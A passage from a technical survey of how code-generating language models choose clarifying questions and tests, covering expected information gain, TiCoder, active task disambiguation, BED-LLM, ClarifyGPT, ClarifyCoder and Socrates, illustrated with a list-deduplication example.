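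Generated tests are often wrong, which hurts methods that trust them. Silva and Perera (2026) found in *BACE* that one such method, AgentCoder, did worse with GPT-OSS-120b than prompting the model directly for a program, and that CodeT fails when the wrong programs form the larger group. Their own system gives every generated program and test an initial 20% probability of being correct and adjusts these probabilities as programs pass and fail tests. It treats the one to three sample outputs in the problem statement as certain, so it rejects any program that fails one. On LiveCodeBench with GPT-5-Mini, it beat the best competing method by 2.5 points. The system asks the user nothing, but the samples come from the person who set the problem and serve the same purpose as approved tests. A request without samples, like the one in the worked example, gives the system no outputs it can treat as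 certain.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests first and then code, and may revise either one when they conflict. This is sensible when the test is wrong. But if the test follows one reading of an ambiguous requirement and the code follows another, changing either removes the conflict, and the agent can't tell from this loop which change the user would want.

### What a test cannot show

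A test covers a single input, but a user who approves it may think they have approved a general rule. If the user approves f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2], a program that removes repeated values and then sorts the result still passes. The program violates the requirement to keep the original order, but sorting doesn't change the result for this list. The input [2, 1, 2] exposes the fault, because keeping the first copies gives [2, 1] and sorting gives [1, 2]. TiCoder will find such an input only if the model generates it, and the fault will matter only if a program in the pool has it.

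Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, places tests at the weakest end of a range of specifications. Stronger ones include postconditions, which are conditions the output must satisfy for every valid input. For almost the same request, to remove duplicates from a list of integers, he writes a postcondition for reading A that requires every element of the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every element that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. This covers all lists, including those nobody thought to test.

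A postcondition is also easy to get wrong. For [1, 2, 3], Lahiri's postcondition accepts [1, 1, 2, 3] because it doesn't restrict how often an element may appear in the result. It also accepts [3, 2, 1], which is wrong if the order has to stay the same. The test f([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3], which couldn't distinguish the readings, rejects both. Users are more likely to notice a wrong output in a short example than a missing clause in a general rule, so tests remain useful for checking the rule. Lahiri also regards tests and postconditions as complementary.

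Tests that compare outputs can't distinguish the slow and fast versions of reading A. A test could impose a time limit, but the result would depend on the machine, and the user would have to know what limit to set. Tests are even less able to check style, since no input shows whether the variable names make sense, so the user has to look at the code or state a preference in words.

Security is partly testable. A test can show that a function rejects one malicious input, but a user who approves the test doesn't learn whether the function rejects others, and many users wouldn't think of the attack at all. Running such tests can also take a lot of preparation. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark that checks security and functionality together, uses an agent to work out whether a piece of code is a script, a server, a command-line tool or an importable module. The agent then prepares an environment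 and writes a script to run the code. If the run fails, the agent has to decide whether the environment, the script or the code was at fault.

Some side effects are easy to ask about with a test, while others are impractical. To find out whether a function should change the original list, a tool can call it on a list and ask the user what that list should contain afterwards, which takes one extra line. A function that updates a database or sends a message needs a realistic starting state, stand-ins for the outside services and several checks on what changed. A model may be able to write all that, but the user would have to read a page of set-up code to answer yes or no. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be practical for tests that need an intricate framework.

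## Choosing the query that settles most

TiCoder ranks yes-or-no tests by how evenly they divide the candidate programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues derive nearly the same rule from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the experiment likely to provide the most information. Here, the experiment is a query and its outcome is the user's answer. Their derivation shows why an even split is best and what that conclusion depends on. It also covers queries with more than two possible answers, which TiCoder's score doesn't handle.

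### Expected information gain

Entropy can measure uncertainty about which program the user wants. If m programs are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ m bits. With eight programs it is 3 bits, and three yes-or-no queries that each halve the set can find the right one.

The information gain of an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The tool must choose a query before it receives the answer, so it averages the gain over all possible answers, weighting each by its probability. This average is the expected information gain (EIG).

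Kobalczyk and colleagues make two assumptions that reduce the calculation to counting. One is that every program has exactly one correct answer to each query, and that the user gives the answer that fits the program they want. A query then partitions the compatible programs, putting each one in the group for its answer. In the worked example, "Should f([1, 2, 1]) return [1, 2]?" puts programs that keep the first copy (reading B) in the yes group, and programs that drop repeated values (A) or keep the last copy (C) in the no group. The open query "What should f([1, 2, 1]) return?" makes three groups.

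The other assumption is a uniform prior, meaning that every compatible program is equally likely to be the intended one. Let H be the set of compatible programs, |H| its size, and Hₐ the group of programs with answer a. The entropy before the query is log |H|. Answer a has probability |Hₐ| / |H| and leaves an entropy of log |Hₐ|, so the expected entropy after the query is

(1 / |H|) Σ |Hₐ| log |Hₐ|,

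where the sum runs over the answers. Subtracting this from log |H| and writing pₐ for |Hₐ| / |H| gives

EIG = −Σ pₐ log pₐ.

Under these assumptions, a query's expected information gain (EIG) equals the entropy of its answer, so the best query is the one whose answer the tool is least able to predict. For an open query about an input, the EIG is also the semantic entropy of the candidate programs on that input.

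To see why equal groups are best, fix the number of answers at n. The function x log x curves upwards, so for a fixed total the sum Σ |Hₐ| log |Hₐ| is smallest when all the groups have the same size, |H| / n. The remaining entropy is then log(|H| / n), and the gain is

log |H| − log(|H| / n) = log n.

Kobalczyk and colleagues give the maximum gain as log(|H| / n), up to a constant factor, but that is the uncertainty left after the query. Taken literally, it implies that queries become less informative as n, the number of possible answers, grows, although they correctly conclude that more answers can bring a larger gain. With ten programs, a yes-or-no query that splits them evenly gains 1 bit and leaves log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

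### Gains in the worked example

The pool of ten candidate programs has three for A, five for B and two for C. For the open query about [1, 2, 1], the gain is the semantic entropy already calculated for that list, 1.49 bits. The other queries work out as follows:

| Query | Group sizes | EIG (bits) | TiCoder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should f([1, 2, 1]) return? | 3, 5, 2 | 1.49 | none |
| Is f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2]? | 5, 5 | 1.00 | 1 |
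| Is f([1, 2, 1]) == [2]? | 3, 7 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| What should f([1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]) return? | 3, 7 | 0.88 | none |
| Is f([1, 2, 1]) == [2, 1]? | 2, 8 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Is f([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]? | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The open query on [1, 2, 1] provides close to 1.58 bits (log₂ 3), the maximum for a question with three possible answers. It also settles which reading the user intends. If the user answers [1, 2], five B programs remain, but they all behave alike on these lists.

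When the user answers only yes-or-no tests, the choice of first test affects how many they have to answer. Starting with [1, 2] identifies the reading after one test half the time and after two otherwise, an average of 1.5. The average is 1.7 when starting with [2] and 1.8 when starting with [2, 1].

When no program crashes, EIG and TiCoder's score always rank yes-or-no tests in the same order, because both rise as the smaller group grows towards half of the pool. But a test that splits the pool three to seven gets 43% of TiCoder's top score and 88% of the largest possible EIG. A moderately uneven split is therefore nearly as informative as an even one, which helps a tool that has to estimate the groups from a few samples.

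Crashes can make the rankings differ. In the `zero_count` example, TiCoder gave its highest score to a test with 8 passes, 11 failures and 61 crashes. If a crash counts as a failed test, the split is 8 to 72 and the EIG is only 0.47 bits. If the user can also answer "it should raise an error", and the tool responds by keeping only the programs that crash, there are three groups and the EIG rises to 1.02 bits. The value of a query therefore depends on which answers the tool accepts and how it uses them.

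Picking the query with the largest gain at each step is a greedy strategy, and it doesn't always minimize the average number of questions. Suppose that 39 programs fall into groups of 15, 7, 6, 6 and 5, and that the tool can ask any yes-or-no question about which group is right. Always choosing the most even split takes 2.31 questions on average. Asking about the group of 15 first, a less even split, takes 2.23. The difference is small here, and planning several queries ahead would take much more computation.

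### The algorithm

Kobalczyk and colleagues call their method active task disambiguation. Each round has six steps:

1. Sample N candidate programs for the current requirement.
2. Have the model write M candidate queries.
3. Find each program's answer to each query. If the query is a test, this only takes running the program.
4. Estimate each query's utility, which is its EIG minus the cost of getting an answer.
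5. Put the query with the highest utility to the user.
6. Add the answer to the requirement and start the next round.

For the estimate in step 4, the tool counts how many programs give each answer, divides the counts by N to get probabilities, and computes the entropy. The printed algorithm has a second slip. It divides by n, the number of different answers, instead of N. For the open query on [1, 2, 1], this would give "probabilities" of 1, 5/3 and 2/3 and a gain of −0.84 bits, which is impossible. The version in the appendix divides each count by the probability it should define. These are probably misprints. Dividing by n wouldn't change the order of yes-or-no queries that split the pool, but it could distort comparisons between open queries with different numbers of answers.

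The method samples programs because Kobalczyk and colleagues suspect that models are better at writing solutions than at judging questions, perhaps because their training data contains few clarifying questions. To choose the best question directly, a model must work out how its possible solutions differ. Sampling the solutions and comparing their answers makes that step explicit.

Step 1 also distinguishes the method from TiCoder, which keeps filtering the programs it wrote at the start. In this method, the model writes new programs in every round with the earlier answers in its prompt, and the tool discards any that fail the tests collected so far. This helps when none of the first programs does what the user intends. For example, if the user wants only consecutive repeats removed and supplies the output for [1, 2, 1], TiCoder has no programs left to return, but a model that is given the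 new example may well infer the intended behavior.

### Results on code

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on 48 HumanEval tasks and 47 from APPS, a benchmark of harder, competition-style problems. For each task, they put up to four queries to a simulated user, whose answers came from the reference solution. In the yes-or-no format, each query was a complete test that the user confirmed or rejected. In the open format, each query was an input for which the user returned the correct output. The baseline asked the model's own query directly, while the EIG method chose the best of five.

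After each answer, the model wrote 20 programs, and the score is the percentage that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The second column gives the range of scores before any query, since each method had its own starting run. Each cell in the later columns gives the score after one query and after four.

| Model and benchmark | No queries | Yes/no, baseline | Yes/no, EIG | Open, baseline | Open, EIG |
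|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 44.1–47.1 | 55.3 → 70.8 | 66.8 → 85.6 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 74.4 → 85.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 69.6–71.4 | 74.6 → 79.6 | 73.6 → 81.5 | 77.1 → 83.5 | 79.5 → 83.8 |
| Llama3-70B, HumanEval | 63.6–63.9 | 71.3 → 78.8 | 79.3 → 87.5 | 72.9 → 81.2 | 79.7 → 85.5 |
| Llama3-8B, HumanEval | 34.6–34.8 | 40.9 → 53.0 | 48.8 → 65.8 | 53.7 → 64.8 | 62.3 → 75.5 |
| GPT-3.5, APPS | 31.2–32.9 | 49.0 → 62.4 | 49.5 → 71.3 | 51.3 → 69.7 | 58.4 → 77.3 |
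| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 34.6–35.9 | 53.9 → 62.9 | 62.0 → 75.3 | 59.2 → 75.1 | 68.0 → 87.2 |
| Llama3-70B, APPS | 37.8–38.4 | 49.0 → 60.1 | 54.7 → 68.5 | 57.1 → 73.5 | 63.4 → 81.6 |
| Llama3-8B, APPS | 8.5–10.6 | 13.5 → 18.5 | 17.0 → 26.9 | 21.8 → 39.2 | 25.3 → 50.7 |

After four queries, choosing queries by EIG beat the baseline in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 9.5 points with yes-or-no queries and 8.0 with open ones. The standard errors are mostly about two points, so the two small differences for GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval could be due to chance. Good selection also saves the user work. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, two yes-or-no queries selected by EIG gave 78.4%, more than the 70.8% from four unselected ones.

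After one selected query, open queries did better than yes-or-no queries in every row. After four, they were still 6 to 24 points ahead on APPS, but slightly behind on HumanEval for GPT-3.5 and Llama3-70B. One likely reason for the large gap on APPS is that a model writing a complete test has to guess the output, and on hard problems it will often guess wrong. If no candidate program produces that wrong output, rejecting it eliminates no candidates. TiCoder avoids this by replacing the guessed output with the candidates' own outputs. Kobalczyk and colleagues don't describe this step, so a better yes-or-no format might have closed part of the gap.

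Kobalczyk and colleagues also observe that selection helps stronger models less. GPT-4o-mini did gain little on HumanEval, but that could be because it already solved about 70% of the tasks without queries and had little room to improve. On APPS, it gained more from selection than the other three models did, about 12 points in both formats. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show whether a current model would choose good queries unaided.

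As with TiCoder, the overall rise in accuracy is weak evidence about ambiguity. Kobalczyk and colleagues left out tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini solved almost every time, which selects for difficulty at least as much as for vague wording. They list six HumanEval requirements that they consider ambiguous, including the apparent source of the worked example, but some of the others are weak examples. In one, the requirement is "the sum of numbers from 1 to i", and the supposed ambiguity is whether to include i. In another, the input's letters are described as separated by spaces, and the supposed ambiguity is what to do when they aren't. The comparison between ways of choosing queries is more reliable, because every method got the same number of answers from the same reference solution.

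### How to weight the candidates

A uniform prior seems wasteful, since a model can roughly estimate which solutions are more likely. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this with a version of Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. In each of ten rounds, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, wrote five candidate questions, and answered each question for each animal. One version of the EIG method weighted the animals equally, and the other weighted them by the model's own probabilities.

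To score a method, they had the model sample ten animals and rank them by likelihood. The target scored 10 if it came first and 0 if it was missing. These are the average scores after ten questions, over 15 target animals:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes one question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Model picks the best of its own five | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| EIG with the model's probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
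| EIG with equal weights | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |

Equal weights did best with all three models. For two of them, using the model's own probabilities did worse than having the model write one question. A model that puts too much probability on a few animals will choose questions that split those animals evenly, even if nearly all the others fall on one side. Equal weights beat letting the model pick by only 0.2 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 1.1 for GPT-3.5.

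The result carries over to code only in part. The animals came from a list of 20, while ten sampled programs can include five that all follow reading B. Weighting each program equally then gives B half of the total weight, which reintroduces the model's bias toward B. A tool could instead give equal weight to each semantic cluster. In the worked example, the three yes-or-no tests on [1, 2, 1] would then tie at 0.92 bits. But a program with an unusual bug would form its own cluster and get as much weight as a reading that half of the programs follow. Weighting by program is probably the safer default when the model makes many errors, though nobody has compared the two methods for choosing tests.

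A wrong prior can lead to the wrong query. Suppose 80% of the people who make the worked example's request want A and 10% want each of the others. TiCoder and the EIG method would both rank the test against [1, 2] above the test against [2], because it divides the pool evenly. But for these users, the test against [1, 2] gains 0.47 bits on average, while the test against [2] gains 0.72. An open query protects against this mistake because its groups subdivide those of any yes-or-no test on the same input, so it gains at least as much whatever the true probabilities are.

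The estimate also depends on which candidates the model produces. To check whether 20 animals were enough, Kobalczyk and colleagues compiled a list of 500 and counted how many still fitted after each of the first six answers. The questions chosen with equal weights left the fewest animals, so the small samples were a reasonable guide. Asking the model for a "diverse, and representative" set helped, mostly with small samples. Over 330 questions, this request raised the average estimated gain from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30.

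A model that can list 20 different animals may still write 20 programs that all follow the same reading of a requirement. When this semantic collapse happens, every test has an estimated gain of zero because the programs all give the same output.

### Questions whose answers the program doesn't determine

EIG equals the entropy of the answer only if each candidate program fixes the answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, criticise earlier methods, including active task disambiguation, for assuming this. Without the assumption, the formula has a second term:

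EIG = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the target is known.

They illustrate it with a game in which the model has to identify a person. "Is this person European?" divides the candidates about evenly, and anyone who knows who the person is can answer it. In their example, the first term is 0.97 and the second is 0.17, so the gain is 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has a first term of 0.89, but the answer is almost as uncertain to someone who knows who the person is. The second term is therefore 0.88, and the gain is only about 0.01 bits. A method that uses only the first term would rate the two questions about equally.

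This criticism matters little for tests of candidate programs. A deterministic program returns one output for each input, so the second term is zero as long as the user answers correctly. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten, the gain from the test against [1, 2] falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The problem is more serious for questions in words. The answer to "Will other people maintain this code?" may be hard to predict, but it wouldn't favour reading A, B or C. If a model has to guess the answer for each candidate program, its guesses will vary, and the question will look informative.

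Choudhury and colleagues' system, BED-LLM, has the model list varied candidates and checks each one against all the previous answers. The system removes duplicates and gives the remaining candidates equal weight, because the model's own probabilities were heavily overconfident. The model then writes possible questions, and the system estimates each question's expected information gain (EIG) from the probability of each answer if a given candidate were correct.

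They tested it on the full 20-question game with six models and three categories (animals, celebrities and things), with 100 targets in each category. On average across these 18 combinations, direct prompting found the target 30% of the time. Choosing the question that split the candidates most evenly, which is in effect Kobalczyk and colleagues' rule, raised this to 55%, and BED-LLM reached 71%. Dropping the second term from BED-LLM lowered its success rate to 58%. Replacing the filtered candidates with the model's unfiltered beliefs lowered it to 27%, below direct prompting. Keeping the candidates consistent with earlier answers therefore mattered more than the exact formula. For code, a tool can easily maintain that consistency by rerunning the collected tests.

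BED-LLM also beat direct prompting in a second experiment, where it asked about film preferences before recommending films. In that experiment, a version without the second term did no better than direct prompting. Models simulated the users in both experiments, and neither involved programs.

### When another query is worth asking

Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's EIG, but in their experiments the penalty is the same for every query, so it can't change which one ranks highest. A tool could use it to decide when to stop asking, but they ran a fixed number of rounds and left that question to future work.

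A tool can stop asking when no available query has an information gain above some threshold. It can't wait for the entropy over programs to reach zero, because the same behaviour can always be written in several ways. After the user has chosen reading B, for example, the five remaining programs still have an entropy of 2.32 bits. The threshold is hard to set in bits, because one bit of information about which copy to keep may matter far more to one user than to another.

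Comparing the cost of an answer with the harm it prevents is more direct. Let L be the cost of delivering the wrong program and c the cost of answering a query, both in minutes of the user's time. Assume that the shares in the pool are the right probabilities and that the tool returns the most common remaining reading. The chance of delivering the wrong program is then:

| Query asked | Chance of a wrong program |
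|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Is f([1, 2, 1]) == [2, 1]? | 0.3 |
| Is f([1, 2, 1]) == [2]? | 0.2 |
| Is f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2]? | 0.2 |
| What should f([1, 2, 1]) return? | 0 |

The test against [1, 2] lowers the chance of error by 0.3, so it is worth asking on its own if c is less than 0.3L. If a wrong program would waste 20 minutes, this query is worth up to six minutes of the user's time, and the open query is worth up to ten.

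The tests against [1, 2] and [2] prevent the same amount of error, even though the first has the larger information gain. The extra information reduces error only if the tool can ask again. After a "no" to [1, 2], reading A has a probability of 0.6 and C has 0.4, and a second query removes the remaining error. That query is worth up to 0.4L, which is more than the first was worth alone. A tool that stops because one query seems not quite worth asking can therefore miss a worthwhile pair.

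A query can also have a positive gain but no practical value. Suppose nine programs follow B and one follows A, and the user gives the wrong answer one time in five. The test against [1, 2] has an EIG of about 0.10 bits. After a "no", B is still the more likely reading, at 69%, so the tool would return the same program whatever the user said.

A similar comparison helps in choosing between open and yes-or-no queries. Kobalczyk and colleagues accept that open queries demand more from the user, and suggest penalising long questions or long expected answers. In the worked example, one open query identifies the intended reading, while yes-or-no tests need 1.5 answers on average. The open query is therefore better if typing an output takes less than 1.5 times as long as judging one, which is probably true for a list of three integers but almost certainly not for a page of formatted text.

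All these calculations assume that the intended program is in the pool. In case it isn't, BED-LLM asks whether the last remaining candidate is the target and adds a "no" to the history so that the search can continue. For code, a final confirmation test, like the one TiCoder needs, would serve the same purpose.

### Training a model to choose

Sampling candidates before every question is slow. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) moved this work into training, so that the model asks a good question directly. Their method, ASIG, uses reinforcement learning. The model tries several continuations from the same point in a game of Twenty Questions, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

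The score combines two rewards. The first is the EIG of the next question, which the system estimates as BED-LLM does. The second covers that question and the two after it, giving 5 points for a correct guess and subtracting 1 for each question that doesn't end the game. Hartmann and colleagues left out the EIG reward for the first 20 of 40 training epochs because the untrained model rarely made a specific guess.

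Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, were trained and then tested on animals and plants, two categories absent from the training games. The smaller model's success rate more than doubled, but the larger model's rose by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. ASIG ran as fast as the untrained model, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long.

ASIG also beat BED-LLM in two of the four comparisons, but that result deserves little weight because Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation of BED-LLM. On animals, the reimplementation made the 14-billion-parameter model perform worse than it did with no method. Choudhury and colleagues saw improvements in all 18 combinations, including a rise from 8% to 63% on animals for a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. A difference that large suggests a problem with the reimplementation or its settings. Hartmann and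 colleagues also haven't yet separated the effects of the two rewards, so it isn't clear how much the EIG reward contributed.

ΔBelief-RL, a related method from February 2026, rewards a model for asking questions that raise the probability it assigns to the correct target. Training therefore requires a known target, which for code could be the reference solution. Expected information gain (EIG) can be calculated without one, but the calculation leaves out any candidate the model fails to list.

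The evidence that these skills transfer to other tasks is weak. On MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient and decides when to give a diagnosis, ASIG raised the smaller model's accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% and left the larger model's almost unchanged (54.1% and 54.2%). MediQ also tests whether a model stops asking at the right time. After training, the smaller model committed to a wrong answer less often (33.4% of cases, down from 36.1%), but the larger one did so slightly more often (22.2%, up from 20.7%).

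Hartmann and colleagues didn't test ASIG on code, where it would probably save less time. In Twenty Questions, a model must answer every candidate question for every candidate. Kobalczyk and colleagues count 125 model calls per round for 20 candidates and five questions. When the questions are tests, running the programs supplies the answers, so the same round takes 25 calls, and 20 of those produce programs that the tool can return to the user.

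## Questions in words and multiple-choice questions

A test covers one input, while the answer to a question in words can give a rule for every input. In the worked example, a tool could ask, "If a value occurs more than once, should the result contain no copy of it, the first copy or the last copy?" A user who answers "the first copy, in the original order" has chosen reading B for all lists. Approving the test f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2] also rules out A (no copy) and C (the last copy), but not the program that sorts its result. The answer in words rules out that program too, even if nobody had thought of it.

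Questions in words can also cover requirements that don't show in the output, such as speed. For example, the answer to "How long will the lists be?" helps a tool decide whether the slow program for reading A is fast enough.

The drawback is that a computer can run a test but not a sentence. Someone has to interpret the user's answer, usually the same model that needed help with the request, and the answer can be as ambiguous as the requirement was:

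| Answer | Readings it fits |
|---|---|
| "Just get rid of the duplicates." | A, B and C |
| "Keep only the unique values." | A, if "unique" means values that occur once; B or C, if it means one copy of each |
| "Keep the first one." | B, or removing only consecutive repeats |
| "Keep the most recent one." | C, if the list runs from oldest to newest; B, if it runs the other way |

A model told to "keep the first one" may pick either reading and write the program without mentioning the other, as it did with the original requirement. The list [1, 2, 1] gives a different result under each of the four readings in the table, since removing only consecutive repeats leaves it unchanged. A tool can therefore ask for the rule in words, which covers more lists than a single test, and then use one test to check that the rule was understood correctly.

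The wording of a question can also exclude the answer a user wants. "Should the function keep the first or the last copy?" assumes that it should keep one. A user who wants reading A has to reject the question, and some users will pick an option anyway.

### From retrieved questions to written ones

One early approach retrieved existing questions instead of writing new ones. CodeClarQA, a 2023 dataset, contains requirements, code, clarifying questions and answers. Mu and colleagues write that the accompanying pipeline selects questions and answers relevant to a new requirement from the dataset and uses them to generate the code. It targets missing operations, such as calls to particular library functions. They also point out that it does less well with other kinds of ambiguity and may fail when the dataset has nothing similar to the new requirement. The worked example shows the first problem.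 If a user confirmed that the program should call the pandas function for duplicate rows, that answer still wouldn't establish which copy to keep, because the function supports all three readings.

ClarifyGPT bases its questions on the differences between programs. After its consistency check sorts the candidate programs into semantic clusters, it picks one program at random from each cluster and puts them in a prompt with the requirement. It instructs the model to work out what each program does, compare them, and identify what in the requirement allowed the difference before writing questions. The prompt also includes three examples, each with a requirement, some conflicting programs and suitable questions. In the worked example, the model would see one program for each of the three readings, and comparing them should lead it to ask about copies.

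Mu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a request to "sort a list of elements". GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks questions about every request without comparing programs, asked five questions. One was about which programming language to use, although the function header was already in Python. ClarifyGPT asked only whether to sort in ascending or descending order. The example is somewhat favorable to ClarifyGPT, which averaged 2.85 questions per flagged requirement.

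It isn't known whether explaining the differences first improves the questions. Neither version of the paper compares this order with asking directly, or with asking without the programs. The closest evidence is in the final version, where Mu, Shi and colleagues (2024) varied the number of examples in the prompts. With GPT-4, average pass@1 over five benchmarks was 62.43% without ClarifyGPT, 63.09% with ClarifyGPT and no examples, 66.09% with one example and 69.60% with three. The instruction to compare the programs was presumably in all three ClarifyGPT runs, so it had very little effect on its own. The examples could have helped by showing the model how to compare programs. But the prompts for the simulated user and for the final code also contained examples, so the gain may have little to do with the questions.

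The final version also adds human ratings. Ten participants answered the questions for the 140 flagged requirements and rated the questions from 0 to 2. The averages were 1.85 for relevance, 1.75 for covering all the ambiguities and 1.80 for usefulness. These scores are high, but the participants saw no alternative questions for comparison. They could also see the benchmark's tests, which makes it easier to understand the purpose of a question.

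The same ten people labelled all 427 requirements in the benchmark as ambiguous or clear, which allowed a comparison with ClarifyGPT's flags that the 2023 version lacked. With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 88% of the requirements they labelled ambiguous, and about 89% of those it flagged had that label. This suggests that most of its questions were about unclear requirements and not just hard ones. However, if the labelling came second, the participants had already worked through some of the flagged requirements and their questions, which could have influenced their labels.

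### Questions that don't separate the programs

A common objection to questions written by a model is that they may be unrelated to the model's readings of the requirement. For example, a question based only on the text might be whether the list can contain negative numbers. The programs for A, B and C all treat negative numbers like any others, so the user's answer doesn't help choose among them.

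Showing the model programs that behave differently partly answers this objection. The question then starts from a real difference, provided the model describes the programs correctly. But ClarifyGPT doesn't check whether the possible answers separate the programs it started from. It also treats every difference alike. If one cluster exists only because its program crashes on an empty list, the model may ask about empty lists, even though the crash is an ordinary bug. The human ratings don't show whether the questions address the differences between the programs, because participants judged relevance to the ambiguity they saw in the requirement, which may not be the one that divided the programs.

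Before asking a question, a tool could check whether the answer would affect what the code does. It would add each possible answer to the prompt in turn, generate a few programs for each, and run them all on the same inputs. If the outputs are the same for every answer, the question isn't worth asking. This check would remove the question about negative numbers and keep the one about copies. It requires extra model calls, and bugs in the generated programs could make a useless question look useful.

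A question's relevance to the model's own readings is also too narrow a standard. If all ten sampled programs keep the first copy, ClarifyGPT finds no difference and asks nothing. A question about which copy to keep would be irrelevant to those programs, but a user who wants reading A needs it. Starting from differing programs avoids wasted questions, but it can't make up for semantic collapse.

### Training a model to ask

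Sampling and running programs before every question takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to train the model to ask on its own. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training teaches models to write code even when the requirement is unclear, because the training data is built on the assumption that every instruction is precise enough.

Wu and colleagues built their training data from the 10,000 programming problems in APPS. They had Google's Gemini rewrite the problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Gemini then wrote clarifying questions after being shown both the original and rewritten problems and told not to mention the original. This produced 29,896 examples, roughly 10,000 of each kind. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to produce the question when given the rewritten problem. They trained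 one version to predict both the problem and the question, and the other to predict only the question.

They tested the models on a revised version of HumanEvalComm, Wu and Fard's benchmark of damaged HumanEval problems. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply asked a question and whether the question was good. Its judgements came within 12% of human ones on a sample of 100 replies. The table gives all results in percent:

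| Model | Replies that ask | Replies with a good question | pass@1, damaged problems | pass@1, original problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 24.12 | 21.29 | 41.95 | 73.62 |
| ClarifyCoder, problem and question | 57.42 | 47.68 | 35.30 | 73.01 |
| ClarifyCoder, question only | 63.61 | 51.93 | 29.38 | 74.85 |

Training more than doubled how often the model asked questions but didn't improve the questions. The judge approved about 88% of the untrained model's questions and 82% of the question-only version's, so the trained model asked more good questions because it asked more often.

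The model also wrote worse code on the damaged problems, even though it received answers to its questions first. Pass@1 fell by more than 12 points, nearly a third, between the untrained model and the question-only version. The drop was largest on contradictory problems, which the untrained model could usually solve without asking. It asked only 2% of the time on these problems and passed 67%. After training, it asked 49% of the time and passed 36%. On incomplete problems, where the untrained model already asked about half the time, pass@1 stayed at 32%.

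One plausible explanation is that the training examples end with the question, so the model never practised writing code after receiving an answer. It may have asked again or used the answer poorly. Mixing in ordinary coding examples might help. When only a fifth of the training examples were about clarification, the model asked 43% of the time, but Wu and colleagues don't report its pass@1 for that mixture.

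Training didn't reduce the model's coding ability on clear requirements. But Wu and colleagues don't report how often the trained model asks questions when the requirements are clear, which matters just as much to a user. If the prompt for the original problems allowed questions and a question counted as a failure, the model can't have asked about more than a quarter of them. If the prompt requested only code, the unchanged score doesn't show whether the model asks unnecessary questions.

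Some of the evidence about quality is also weak. To show that the rewritten problems were ambiguous, Wu and colleagues measured how hard they were for a language model to predict, and found them harder to predict than the clarifying questions. The relevant comparison would have been with the original problems. Their example of a good question also doesn't address the missing information. The requirement says that the function returns True if the list has two distinct elements "that", and then breaks off before giving the condition the elements must satisfy. ClarifyCoder asked what the function should return if there are two distinct elements, which the text already says.

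Examples in the prompt could not replace fine-tuning. DeepSeek Coder asked questions less often once the prompt had three or more examples. But in ClarifyGPT, examples accounted for most of the gain. This may be partly because ClarifyGPT's consistency check determines when to ask, so the model only has to learn how to write the question.

In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) also separate the two decisions. They trained a small classifier to detect unclear requests and a 1-billion-parameter model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, to write the questions, both on synthetic data from GPT-4o-mini. In a user study with 100 unclear requests, participants preferred the trained model's questions to those of the same model without this training in 68% of cases for precision and focus, but in only 45% for fit with the task. The comparison model is very small, so its questions should be easy to improve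 on.

After each reply, the classifier checks whether the request is clear enough. In the paper's example, the system asks which fields a function should fetch about a user and what to do if the request to the server fails. The user answers only the first question, but the classifier labels the request clear. The final code returns an error message on failure, which the user never chose. Asking several questions in one message saves time, but a tool should track which ones the user has answered.

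### How Socrates builds multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question avoids much of the trouble with vague answers because the meaning of each option is fixed in advance. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces Socrates, a system that describes a situation and has the user pick the behaviour they want. In one example, the user chooses what a program should return if a table has several rows for the same user: one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record.

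Each question has a condition φ on the input and a list of possible facts ψ₁, …, ψₖ about the output. A program fits option i if its output satisfies ψᵢ on every input that satisfies φ. Logicians call such a statement a Hoare triple. Each candidate program must fit exactly one option, so Socrates can use any answer to select which programs to keep.

Socrates works in restricted languages for tables and images and doesn't support general Python, but its method is easy to follow on the pool of three A programs, five B programs and two C programs:

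1. **Find conditions that separate pairs.** For each pair of programs P and Q, an SMT solver looks for simple conditions that guarantee P(x) ≠ Q(x) for every input x that meets them. "Some value occurs more than once" always separates A from B and from C. It doesn't always separate B from C, which agree on [1, 2, 2]. "The list has the form [x, y, x], with x and y different" separates all three readings.
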